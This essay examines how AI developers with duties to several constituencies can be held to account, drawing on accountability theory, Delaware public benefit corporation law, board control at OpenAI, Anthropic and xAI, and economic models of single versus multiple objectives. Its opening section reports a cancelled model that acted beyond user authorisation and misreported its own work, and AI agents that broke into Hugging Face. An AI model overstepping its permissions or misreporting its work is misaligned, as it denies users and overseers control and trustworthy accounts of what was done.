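# Holding AI developers to account when they owe duties to several groups and share no common measure

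## What accountability requires and who AI developers answer to

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have taken on legal duties or made promises to people other than their investors. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public good and the interests of people the company affects alongside investors' returns. Both have also made promises to users, the public and their own safety researchers. The groups to which a company owes a duty or has made a promise are its constituencies. Investors can judge a company by its profits or share price, but no comparable figure shows whether it has done right by all its constituencies. Anyone who wants to hold it to account therefore has to decide who may question it, what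 standard to judge it by, and what happens if its answers are inadequate.

OpenAI's decision on 28 September 2026 to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates the difficulty. The model was due in October, for use in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. It had improved on what Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called "model laziness". But it also went beyond what users had authorised and sometimes misreported its own work, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026). It would continue without asking permission and turn to outside tools even where that might be unsafe, according to Anews' *OpenAI scraps release of newest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

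Investors had a commercial reason to want the release. OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it usually launches new models, was a day away, and Anthropic released a rival model on the day of the cancellation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Users had reason to want an assistant that finishes hard jobs and tells the truth about what it did, and this model was better at finishing jobs but worse at telling the truth about them. The public had a stake because OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. The company's own researchers had raised the concerns that held the model back, as Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays new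 AI model over security concerns* (2026).

Jain spoke of a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and having it persist when a task gets hard. There is no agreement on how much persistence makes up for a given amount of deception, and these four groups probably could not reach one.

### What accountability consists of

Scholars of public administration mostly follow Bovens's 2007 paper *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever the actor answers to, such as a minister, a court, an auditor or even a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than everyday use, in which "accountable" means little more than "well behaved".

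Consequences must be possible, but they need not follow. A forum that approves of what it hears has still held the actor to account, and a different body may impose any penalty. An ombudsman, for example, can expose waste and leave parliament to act. But Bovens requires that someone be able to question the actor's explanation. Transparency is therefore not enough, because a company can publish a long safety report without any particular body scrutinising it. Consultation is not enough either, because it gathers views before a decision, while accountability in this sense comes afterwards.

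By this definition, the Astra decision was a weak case of accountability. OpenAI was the actor, and Jain explained its conduct to a newspaper, which could ask questions and print an unflattering story. But the company chose how much to explain and when. Three days earlier its chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted that OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing incidents with its AI systems, and a company with a firm obligation to explain would not be free to set its own pace. The press accounts also did not identify the person or body inside OpenAI that made the decision. Outsiders often cannot tell who contributed what to an organisation's conduct, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. They can treat the organisation as a single actor or blame the person at the top, but either approach may miss whoever was responsible.

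The reverse difficulty, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes, is more serious here. An organisation may answer to legislators, courts, regulators, professional peers and interest groups, who want different information and apply different criteria. Courts can judge most easily because they have detailed legal standards. Interest groups and members of the public often have no power to judge or punish.

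Jonathan Koppell gave the best-known account of what can then go wrong. Koppell (2005), in *Pathologies of Accountability*, separated five things that people mean by the word:

- transparency, or whether the organisation revealed the facts;
- liability, or whether it suffered for its failures;
- controllability, or whether it did what its masters wanted;
- responsibility, or whether it followed the rules;
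- responsiveness, or whether it met the needs of those it serves.

OpenAI's cancellation does well on responsibility, since the company applied its own safety standard, but worse on responsiveness, at least towards customers who were waiting for a more persistent model. Koppell's own case was ICANN, which administers the internet's address system. Its leaders struggled with critics who held incompatible ideas of what it owed them, a condition Koppell named "multiple accountabilities disorder". *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* (Schillemans and Bovens, 2011) quotes Koppell's description of an organisation that swings between obeying its overseers and courting its customers, and in the end displeases both.

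In such a case, accountability fails at the stage of judgment. The company can still explain itself and forums can still question it, but a forum needs a standard to judge the answers. Bovens's definition takes that standard for granted, while the political scientist Johan Olsen includes it explicitly. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes his formulation, in which accountability includes "formulating and applying normative standards for assessing conduct". If every forum applies its own standard, the company will meet some and fail others whatever it does, and the consequences will depend on which forum happens to be strongest.

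Answering to many forums harms Koppell's organisation, but a shrewder one can benefit from it. Schillemans and Bovens note that an actor with many forums can take its case to the friendliest. They cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who observed that increasing the number of parties one answers to can be a clever way to weaken accountability while appearing to welcome it. A company that says it serves humanity, its users and its investors could do this, since almost any decision will please one of the three.

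Answering to several forums leads to conflicting demands less often than the theory suggests. In *Conflictual Accountability*, Schillemans, Overman and colleagues (2021) surveyed the heads of public agencies in seven countries. Nearly all answered to several forums that mattered to them, but only about half thought those forums expected conflicting things. In *Dissecting multiple accountabilities*, Aleksovska and Schillemans (2022) ran an experiment in which 270 Dutch regulators responded to realistic scenarios. Both the number of forums and the conflict between their demands affected how likely the regulators were to seek help or procrastinate, and conflict had the stronger effect.

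These studies cover public officials, so the proportions may not hold for AI companies, but the distinction still applies. In the Astra case, hardly anyone had an interest in a model that misreports its own work, so a forum could have judged that failing without first ranking the constituencies. The hard disagreement was only over how far a model should continue without permission. Some scholars also think overlapping forums are useful, because conflicting demands can make an organisation consider more of what matters before it decides.

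### Who owns, who votes and who decides

Company law provides one forum, the shareholders (called stockholders in Delaware law). They own the company and ordinarily elect its board of directors, which sets strategy and appoints the chief executive. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of care and loyalty. They must inform themselves before they decide, and they may not put their own interests ahead of the company's. The certificate of incorporation creates the company and sets its purpose and classes of shares.

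Share classes let a company separate voting power from financial returns. Anthropic has five classes, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Members of the public buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class F is a single share that pays nothing and gives the seven founders 50.1% of the vote on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, holds Class T, which also pays nothing but lets the trust elect a majority of the board. Employees have a class with limited votes, and business partners have one with almost none.

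A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose certificate of incorporation also names a public benefit. Its directors must balance that benefit, the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects. It must report on its progress at least every two years, but the law does not require an independent audit, according to an explainer that CNA carried in September 2026.

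Only two of the five leading Western developers now have this form. The position in early December 2026 was as follows.

| Developer | Legal form | Who elects the board |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware PBC, not yet listed on a stock exchange | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and removes the directors |
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC, listed in November 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority; the founders' 50.1% vote decides the other seats |
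| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, a for-profit company owned by Alphabet | Alphabet's stockholders, whose shares carry unequal votes |
| Meta | For-profit company | Meta's stockholders, whose shares carry unequal votes |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a for-profit Texas corporation listed in June 2026 | Holders of SpaceX's Class B shares, nearly all of them Elon Musk's, elect a majority |

xAI has changed its form most often. It became a benefit corporation under Nevada law in April 2023 and quietly gave up the status in May 2024, yet it was still claiming it in court a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. On 2 February 2026 Musk's rocket company SpaceX absorbed xAI's parent, a date that appears in Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing*. The board that matters is therefore SpaceX's.

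SpaceX's Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of its directors, according to its *S-1/A*, a filing for its stock-market listing. Before the listing, Musk held 93.6% of that class and 85.1% of all votes, investingLive (2026) reported. Only Class B holders can remove Musk, and Fortune (2026) quoted a letter in which critical fund overseers concluded that he could lose the job only by voting against himself. Pritchard (2026), in *SpaceX and Tesla Near a Merger*, wrote that the two companies could agree to merge by the end of the year. A merger would give xAI a different parent again, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put Musk's share of the votes in the combined company at about 74% if the high-vote shares carry over.

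Musk's control makes SpaceX a "controlled company" under the stock exchange's rules, which exempts it from needing a majority of independent directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is also a controlled company, because of its trust. Anthropic has used the exemption to seat its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. The status covers different kinds of control, since one man with an enormous financial stake chooses most of SpaceX's board, while trustees with no financial stake choose most of Anthropic's.

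Unequal voting rights also limit what ordinary stockholders can achieve as a forum. Both Meta and Alphabet have them (The Next Web, 2026). At Meta, activist stockholders spent years trying to raise the issue of children's safety at annual meetings, and the company pushed back. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The activists could ask questions at annual meetings, but the agreement did not come from one.

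### Three kinds of obligation

Control of a company's board does not determine what the company owes or to whom. Bovens sorted obligations by whether the actor answers because a superior demands it, because a contract requires it, or voluntarily. For AI developers, it helps to ask what happens if the company refuses.

Courts can enforce some duties, including fiduciary duty and a PBC's duty to balance its three interests. OpenAI's certificate adds an unusual duty that requires its directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' interests, on safety and security questions. But a court acts only when someone entitled to sue does so. To enforce a PBC's balancing duty, investors must own, alone or as a group, at least 2% of the stock or $2 million worth of it. A user whom a model has deceived, or a company whose servers an agent has broken into, cannot sue under this duty, though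 they may have other claims for the harm.

Contractual and regulatory commitments bind a company to parties that need not own shares, such as customers, business partners or public authorities. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025 on conditions it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. These include preserving the power of a committee of the nonprofit's board to halt a model release. Florida's attorney general was seeking a court order imposing a further restriction when OpenAI withdrew Astra.

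Everything else is a public promise. Examples include the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, and Jain's assurance that OpenAI has "an extremely high bar" for safety. Developers' safety frameworks, their published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards, are also mostly promises, unless a law or contract has made them binding. A company can usually rewrite its promises on its own, and breaking one is more likely to damage its reputation, drive away staff and lose customers' trust than to lead to a lawsuit.

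OpenAI set the standard that Astra failed, so that standard is the closest thing here to a promise. The clause in the certificate would help the directors defend themselves against an investor who resented the lost sales. Neither the standard nor the clause lets users or outsiders demand the test results, and neither would have let them stop the release if OpenAI had decided to go ahead.

Holding an AI developer with duties to several groups to account starts with an old objection, that a company with several objectives cannot be held to any of them. If the objection fails, the next steps are to read the founding documents for what they promise and to whom, and then to find out who controls the board, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. A mission to benefit humanity is too broad to check, so it has to be broken into narrower commitments, which can be checked using evidence from company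 reports, internal records and outside assessors. Stockholders can challenge a bad decision in court, but safety staff, users and the public need other means. The remaining questions are whether any of these arrangements has changed a decision that cost a company money, and how much the evidence as a whole can support.

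## Whether a company needs a single objective to be held to account

Some economists and company lawyers have long argued that a company should have a single objective, normally its value to investors, because otherwise nobody can tell whether its managers have done well. If they are right, the duties that OpenAI and Anthropic have taken on make both companies harder to hold to account.

### The case for one objective

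The economist Michael Jensen pointed out in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, And The Corporate Objective Function* (2001) that a manager cannot maximise two things at once when more of one means less of the other. Suppose the owners want both higher profit this year and a larger share of the market. At some point a price cut will win customers but lose money, and the owners' instruction does not settle whether to make it. Whether or not the manager cuts the price, one of the two figures will look good, so the owners cannot say that the manager disobeyed.

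Jensen extended the criticism to the Balanced Scorecard, a management tool that sets financial results beside other measures of a business's performance. Jensen thought it could help managers understand what makes a company valuable to its shareholders, but opposed using it to judge managers or set their pay because, without a single score, it gives no clear way to tell good performance from poor.

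An invented example shows how much depends on the missing score. A board must decide what to do with a finished AI model, and everyone agrees on a rating from 0 to 10 for how good each option is for each group. Under a staged release, a few users get the model first. Releasing it without telling the safety staff is slightly worse for investors than an open release, because some staff will leave when they find out. The last three columns give weighted averages of the ratings. Where one group has a weight of 0.7, each of the others has 0.1.

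| Option | Investors | Users | Public | Safety staff | Equal weights | 0.7 on investors | 0.7 on the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 5.0 | **7.4** | 3.2 |
| Staged release | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | **6.0** | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Delay | 2 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 5.5 | 3.4 | **7.6** |
| Release now without telling staff | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 3.0 |

A board that has already made up its mind can find defensible weights to justify its choice. The staged release scores highest under equal weights, release now under a heavy weight on investors, and delay under a heavy weight on the public. The weights need not be very lopsided. If the other three groups share the remainder equally, release now scores higher than the staged release once investors' weight passes 0.44, and delay scores higher than the staged release once the public's weight passes 0.36.

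A duty to balance interests without set weights therefore permits three of the four options. It rules out only the release that staff do not know about, which few boards would choose even without a legal duty, because it is worse for investors and staff than an open release and no better for anyone else.

The example also makes balancing look easier than it is, because it assumes that everyone agrees on the scores. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) asked where directors would get them. Directors might convert every effect into money, but they would then need a price for employees' psychological well-being or for a change in the local crime rate. They would also have to choose between maximizing the total benefit and distributing it fairly. People could also disagree about whom to count, such as whether a company moving a plant should consider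 the workers who gain jobs at the new site as well as those who lose them at the old one, or whether future customers count as much as present ones.

### What a floor can exclude

A board can be constrained without agreed weights if it has to meet a floor, a minimum score for one group that gains to the others cannot make up for. Suppose the public must score at least 5. Both versions of immediate release score 2 and fail, while the staged release and delay pass. The board that put 0.7 on investors would now have to choose the staged release, even though it still thinks investors' interests matter most. An outsider can check that the board met the floor by looking only at the public's score.

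A company can also combine a floor with a single objective. If its objective is to do as well as it can for investors, provided the public scores at least 5, the staged release is the only right answer in the table. In principle, ordinary companies operate this way under safety and environmental law.

Someone still has to set the level of each floor. A floor of 2 for the public would exclude nothing, and a floor of 7 would leave only delay. Giving all four groups a floor of 5 leaves only the staged release, and giving them all 7 leaves the board with no permissible option. Floors are also crude, because a floor of 5 for the public rejects an option that scores 4.9 for the public and 10 for everyone else, yet accepts one that scores 5 for every group. Someone who agrees with Jensen could fairly call that wasteful.

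Setting a minimum standard in advance lets people argue about how much risk the public should bear before anyone knows which model will fail the test, and before the company has lost sales to explain. Developers' safety frameworks set such standards. A standard loses most of this advantage if the company can lower it as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

### Whether broad duties shield managers

Bebchuk and Tallarita describe themselves as "friends, not foes, of stakeholder interests", using "stakeholders" to mean every constituency except shareholders. Their main objection to a duty to serve stakeholders is that it makes managers less accountable to shareholders without making them accountable to anyone else. Supporters of such a duty do not usually propose letting employees or customers vote for directors or sue them, so those groups have only a promise that managers will use their discretion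 well.

Company lawyers have used the promise to serve several groups to protect managers. Bebchuk and Tallarita trace the arguments of Martin Lipton, a prominent adviser to managements, over four decades. Lipton cited the interests of employees and local communities to defend directors' right to refuse takeovers. He also cited the benefit to groups other than shareholders when he argued for five-year terms for directors and against making it easier for shareholders to nominate or replace them. Each proposal made managers more secure, whether or not it helped employees.

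They argue that requiring directors to balance interests, rather than just permitting it, would not solve this, because supporters of such a duty also want courts to keep deferring to directors' business judgment. Outsiders know much less than directors about a complicated decision and would struggle to tell an honest attempt at balance from a pretence.

Public benefit corporations have prompted the same worry. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) notes that Delaware's courts have not yet defined what the duty to balance requires. In an interview with Latsonas, Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit shareholder of Patagonia, a clothing company that is a public benefit corporation, worried that boards can cite several competing aims to protect their decisions from real scrutiny. This is one person's opinion, but he has reason to speak well of public benefit corporations.

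OpenAI may be an especially hard case. Delaware designed the public benefit corporation for businesses that wanted to add a public purpose, but OpenAI began with a mission and used the form to add profit. Goldblatt argues in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* that protections meant for directors who sacrifice profit for a mission now cover directors who do the reverse. Goldblatt finds no benchmark for testing how the directors balance mission and profit, because the mission is so diffuse and the profit motive has become legitimate.

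The classic defence of insulated boards, Blair and Stout's *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law* (1999), accepts much of this description and treats it as a strength. Blair and Stout point out that shareholders are not the only people who put something into a company that they cannot easily take out. An engineer, for example, may spend years learning systems that no other employer uses. Nobody can say exactly how much of the resulting profit came from the engineer and how much from the investor. If they agree in advance how to split the profit, each has a reason to slack, and if they wait until afterwards, they will waste effort fighting over it. So they hand control to a board that no single group commands and let it settle their disputes, an arrangement Blair and Stout call a mediating hierarchy. A board that had to obey shareholders could not fill this role, because employees would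 expect it to take the shareholders' side.

This explains why a group might want a board it does not control, but not how an outsider should judge that board. Blair and Stout oppose a fixed rule for dividing the proceeds. They say only that the board must give each team member enough to keep the coalition together, and that many divisions would meet this requirement.

Members can enforce that minimum because they can leave. Investors can refuse new money, users can switch to a rival and researchers can resign. Members of the public can't do this, because they were never on the team. A company whose servers an AI agent has broken into, for example, has nothing to withdraw. The mediating board therefore gives the weakest protection to the people who may suffer the worst harm.

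The theory also fits some companies better than others. *Measuring the Domain of Mediating Hierarchy* (Coates, 1999) reviewed data on American public companies and found that the theory clearly did not describe the many that were dominated by managers or controlled by a single shareholder. SpaceX, which Musk controls, would be an example today. *Team Production Revisited* (2021) defends the theory as a description of companies in general, even after two decades in which shareholders gained power.

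Neither side's account fully fits OpenAI or Anthropic. Bebchuk and Tallarita predict that directors will favour shareholders, largely because shareholders elect them and they are paid in stock. In 20 large companies whose chief executives helped to lead the Business Roundtable, an American business association that had promised in 2019 to serve all stakeholders, stock made up 56% of outside directors' average pay. The argument about elections is weaker where a nonprofit or a trust chooses most of the board, but the argument that outsiders cannot judge the result is just as strong.

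### How courts judge trustees

Courts have long judged people who owe duties to several others and have no common measure to guide them. For example, a trustee may hold a fund that pays an income to a widow for life and then passes to her children. Shares with high dividends suit the widow, while shares that grow in value suit the children. A court asks whether the trustee acted honestly and within the terms of the trust, had no personal stake in the choice, found out the relevant facts and considered both interests. It then asks whether a reasonable trustee could have reached the decision. It does not normally work out the ideal mix of shares.

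Blair and Stout think that directors in law are more like trustees than agents who take orders. The safe harbor for public benefit corporations is similar, because it protects balancing decisions that are informed and disinterested. A court using this approach would probably accept any of the three open options in the table. But it could criticise a board that chose the staged release without asking the safety staff what they had found. The scores would not show that fault, because the option itself was defensible.

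The weakness of this approach is that a board can fake a good process. It can commission reports it intends to ignore and keep careful minutes of a discussion that changed nobody's mind. Courts could instead review how the board balanced the groups' interests. Bebchuk and Tallarita consider this option, which would make judges the chief decision-makers on how companies treat their stakeholders, in a footnote and doubt that anyone on either side of the debate would support it.

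### When harm falls on outsiders

The argument for one objective also depends on having a number that measures that objective properly. For a listed company, that number is usually the share price. OpenAI has no listed shares, so its investors must rely on occasional valuations. The larger difficulty is that even a share price reflects harm to outsiders only as far as investors expect the company to pay for it.

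Suppose a company worth $100 billion can earn a further $2 billion by releasing a model, but the release has a 1% chance of doing $500 billion of damage to other people. The shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most about $1 billion, and the release still looks profitable to them. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the release leaves society as a whole $3 billion worse off in expectation. A manager whose only objective was the share price would release the model, and the shareholders would have good reason to approve.

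Bebchuk and Tallarita accept that companies seriously harm outsiders. They would address this through laws, regulations and taxes, which they fear companies' promises will delay. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales doubt that regulation is enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published by the Harvard Law Review in 2025, sets out their 2017 argument and applies it to AI companies. Governments cannot make companies pay for all the harm they cause, and preventing harm often costs less than repairing it. Leaving coal unburnt, for example, costs less than removing the pollution from the air afterwards. The same is plausibly true of an AI model that can break into computer networks.

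Hart and Zingales conclude that companies should serve their shareholders' welfare, which includes the things shareholders care about besides money. This keeps the company answerable to one group but loses the convenience of judging it by a single number. Shareholders disagree about how much profit they would give up for cleaner air or safer AI, and no market price measures this, so someone has to ask them.

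Even shareholders who care about the harm a company does may not act on that concern. Hart and Zingales imagine a bidder who offers a high price for a company and plans to raise its profits by polluting more. A shareholder with a tiny holding knows that selling will hardly affect the outcome, feels little responsibility for it and sells. Directors who want to keep control expect this and adopt the dirtier policy themselves. Hart and Zingales call this process amoral drift. The remedies they discuss, such as unequal voting rights or a board like that of a charitable foundation, all take power from ordinary shareholders.

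OpenAI and Anthropic have both taken power from shareholders, but the Harvard chapter argues that this will not be enough. Employees and large technology partners also have claims on the companies' future profits, and the companies cannot easily manage without either group. Taking power from shareholders does little to reduce the pressure from these groups, so who else profits matters as much as who votes.

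### Measured and unmeasured work

Replacing the share price with better measures creates another problem, because people neglect whatever the measures leave out. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) expressed this familiar complaint mathematically in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, a principal hires an agent to do several tasks and can measure some of them better than others.

A small version of the model has two tasks. Task 1 might be shipping products on time, which anyone can measure, and task 2 might be looking for dangers that nobody has yet noticed. The agent puts effort t₁ into the first and t₂ into the second, at a personal cost of

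½(t₁² + t₂²) + 0.5·t₁·t₂.

The last term makes each task more tiring the more the agent does of the other. The agent also gets some satisfaction from both kinds of work, worth 1 per unit of effort, and the company pays a bonus of b per unit on task 1 only. The agent therefore maximises

(1 + b)·t₁ + t₂ − cost.

At the best choice, the reward for a little more of each task equals its extra cost, so 1 + b = t₁ + 0.5·t₂ and 1 = t₂ + 0.5·t₁. Solving these gives t₁ = ⅔ + 4b/3 and t₂ = ⅔ − 2b/3.

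| Bonus on task 1 | Effort on task 1 (measured) | Effort on task 2 (unmeasured) | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

The agent still cares about task 2, but the bonus has drawn so much effort into task 1 that any work on task 2 has become too burdensome. From outside, the agent looks busier than before, and the only available measure has tripled.

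The bonus is a mistake if the neglected work is valuable enough. With these costs, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula implies that the company should pay no bonus once a unit of task 2 is worth at least twice as much to it as a unit of task 1. Their main example was teachers. Critics of paying teachers by test results feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the tested skills. In 1989, a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina was caught giving pupils the answers.

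The model is a reason not to judge a developer by revenue or share price alone, and equally a reason not to use a scorecard of whatever is easy to count, such as the number of safety tests run. It does not entirely refute Jensen, because the principal in it has a single aim but no way to measure it. A company can have one clear objective and still do badly because it pays people according to the nearest available number.

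Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two remedies besides flat pay. The principal can restrict the competing activity, since rules can partly replace rewards where performance is hard to assess. A rule that no model ships before a review is complete is one such restriction, which is a further argument for floors. The principal can also divide the jobs, giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another with weaker incentives. For example, a developer could keep its safety reviewers' pay independent of product launches.

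All of this depends on the agent's inner motive. If the agent got no satisfaction from task 2, they would put no effort into it, whether or not there was a bonus. Weak incentives therefore protect safety work only if the company employs people who want to do it.

### Several groups pulling on one company

A developer also faces several groups that want different things and can each reward or punish it. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) models this situation, in which several principals independently try to influence one agent. One of its examples is a firm taxed by several levels of government, each hoping to raise revenue and change how the firm behaves. An AI developer is in a similar position when investors offer a higher valuation for a quick release and a regulator threatens a fine for a careless one.

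Each principal sets its terms with the others' terms in mind, and can partly cancel the incentives they offer. Bernheim and Whinston proved that the combined incentives still induce whatever action the agent takes at the lowest possible cost. But that action may leave the principals worse off as a group than if they had cooperated. This extra loss arises only when the principals cannot see what the agent does and so could not have achieved the ideal result even by acting together. Better evidence about a company's conduct may therefore reduce the damage from its overseers' disagreements as well as from their ignorance.

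Strong incentives are even harder to provide when an agent has several tasks and several principals. *Incentives in Common Agency* suggests making monitoring depend on results as a partial remedy, since this can lead the agent to treat the tasks as complementary. The remedy works only if the agent's risk aversion falls quickly enough as its wealth increases, so it is not yet a plan regulators could use.

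Shareholders often disagree about what a company should do, but Bernheim and Whinston count them as a single principal because they have a procedure for deciding collectively on managers' pay. Since they can vote, they do not need a common measure of success, and in principle other constituencies could do without one too.

Giving every group a vote for directors would be hard to arrange. Bebchuk and Tallarita ask how many directors each group would elect, and how customers, who are spread across a country and keep changing, would choose theirs. A majority of the board could ignore any one group's directors, or the board could become deadlocked. A foundation or trust that appoints directors on behalf of people who cannot vote avoids these difficulties. But someone then has to hold the foundation or trust to account, and the people it acts for cannot remove it.

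### What can be judged without a common measure

The objection that a company needs a single objective to be held to account succeeds against a company that promises only to balance several groups' interests. Without weights for those interests, nobody can show that a board chose the best of several defensible options, pay its executives by a single score for overall conduct, or rank developers by how well they have served everyone. Disputes about how much profit to give up for a little more safety, above any agreed minimum, will remain unresolved.

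Other judgments don't require ranking the groups. An outsider with the right evidence can establish whether a company told the truth, met a minimum standard, followed its own procedure and kept people with a personal stake out of the decision. A court can ask whether directors informed themselves and whether any reasonable board could have decided as they did. A body that can remove directors doesn't need a formula to do so, much as voters can dismiss a government while disagreeing about what it did wrong. These checks correspond to what Koppell called transparency, responsibility and controllability, and a company that fails them can face liability. Responsiveness is harder to judge because satisfying one group often means disappointing another.

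Each of these checks needs something definite, such as a minimum that managers cannot lower on their own, a required step, a right to information or a power of dismissal. A company's founding documents may provide these, or only a promise to balance the groups' interests.

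## What the founding documents promise, and to whom

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written the benefit of humanity into their certificates of incorporation, but they bind their directors differently when that benefit would cost investors money. Four questions bring out such differences in any developer's documents:

- Who does the text name?
- What does the company owe them: a result, an effort or only consideration?
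- Which interest comes first when two conflict?
- Who can change the text, and whose agreement do they need?

A promise that a company can delete on its own lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it. It also matters which document contains the promise, because a certificate of incorporation binds a company's directors, while a prospectus describes the company to investors. Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 stock-market listing, but the words were not legally binding, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).

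### What Delaware's law requires

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013. Section 362 of its corporation law requires these companies to name at least one specific public benefit in their certificate of incorporation. The benefit must be a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on people or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. It can be medical, cultural, scientific or of another kind. The eyewear company Warby Parker names access to products and services that promote vision and eye health, according to CNA.

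Section 365(a) requires the board to balance this benefit against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company materially affects. The law does not define "materially affected". It also does not rank the three interests, so a board may favour any of them in a particular case. The board must consider the interests of affected people but does not owe them a particular result. Under section 365(b), even the duty to consider their interests is not owed to them personally.

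The balancing duty removes a priority that investors in an ordinary company have. When an ordinary board sells the company, it generally has to seek the highest reasonable price. A Delaware judge ruled in 2026 that a public benefit corporation's board does not have to, CNA reported.

The benefit has to be specific, but it need not be measurable. A company could promise to supply a given number of glasses to people who cannot afford them, but the law also accepts "the benefit of humanity". The directors choose the standards for reporting the company's progress. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic's arrangements give it wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society.

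Delaware has also made the status much easier to take on and give up. In 2013, converting to a public benefit corporation required approval from 90% of a company's stock. The state lowered that threshold to two-thirds in 2015. Leaving the form or changing the named benefit also required a two-thirds vote. Amendments in 2020 replaced these special votes with a simple majority, unless the company's certificate sets a higher bar. The amendments also ended a special right that let stockholders who opposed a conversion sell their shares to the company at a price set by a court.

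Easier entry makes sense if the aim is for more companies to adopt the form, since an investor may hesitate to back a change that is hard to reverse. But easier exit weakens the commitment of companies that adopt it, because a board and a majority of the votes can now end a duty that once took two-thirds of the stock to end.

### Anthropic's certificate

Anthropic's certificate of 7 May 2026 commits it "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". Only the word "responsibly" describes how the company should behave, and the text sets no minimum standard for releases. Because the promised benefit is "long term", directors can also accept worse outcomes for today's users for the sake of people in the future, or claim to be doing so.

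As far as outsiders know, the wording has changed once. In 2021 the purpose was the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to Willison (2026), who used certificates that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the State of Delaware. Every later version up to 2024 used the present wording. The older wording would have been no easier to check, so little was lost.

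Anthropic relies on the law's three-way balance to resolve conflicts. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported that the company's prospectus lists the same three interests. The prospectus warns that the board may not resolve conflicts between them in stockholders' favour, and that the company's decisions may conflict with stockholders' financial interests even in the long term. These warnings would help Anthropic answer a disappointed investor, but they are not a promise to anyone else, because the board remains equally free to put investors first.

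Under Delaware's default rule, the board must propose any amendment to the certificate, and a majority of the voting power must approve it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the vote on general matters. The founders and the trust's directors could therefore rewrite the purpose clause together, unless the certificate has stricter requirements for changing it. It has had them for other provisions. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis, reports that in the 2024 certificate, changing the provisions on the trust required at least 75% of the board and a special stockholder vote.

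Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust's share passes to someone who does not support its mission. According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. This protects the purpose from a new holder of the share, but not from an amendment that both the board and the stockholders support.

### OpenAI's certificate

OpenAI's certificate of 28 October 2025 says its mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly an AI system that can match people at most kinds of work. The certificate adds that the company may pursue this mission by conducting or funding AI research, which excludes very little.

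The more important clause concerns whether the mission takes priority. By default, the directors of a public benefit corporation have no primary duty to its mission. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's original plan to restructure, pointed this out in 2025 and argued that the certificate would have to create that duty. OpenAI agreed to do so for safety and security issues, on which its directors may consider only the mission. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) expressly bars them from considering stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest" on these issues. Delaware News (2025) reports that Delaware's attorney general secured the same commitment.

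"Any other interest" includes the interests of users and staff as well as investors. The directors would normally weigh the interests of users and staff in their own right, as people the company materially affects. On a safety question, users and staff, like stockholders, count only as part of humanity. For example, the directors could not release Astra just because customers wanted a more persistent model; they would have to believe that the release served humanity.

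A determined director might easily believe this. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, wrote that the new structure "ensures the company's mission and commercial success advance together" (Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*). Someone who holds that view can argue that the mission favours a quick release because revenue pays for research that benefits humanity. The rule forbids directors to count investors' returns as a goal in themselves, but it cannot easily stop them from favouring revenue as a way to serve the mission.

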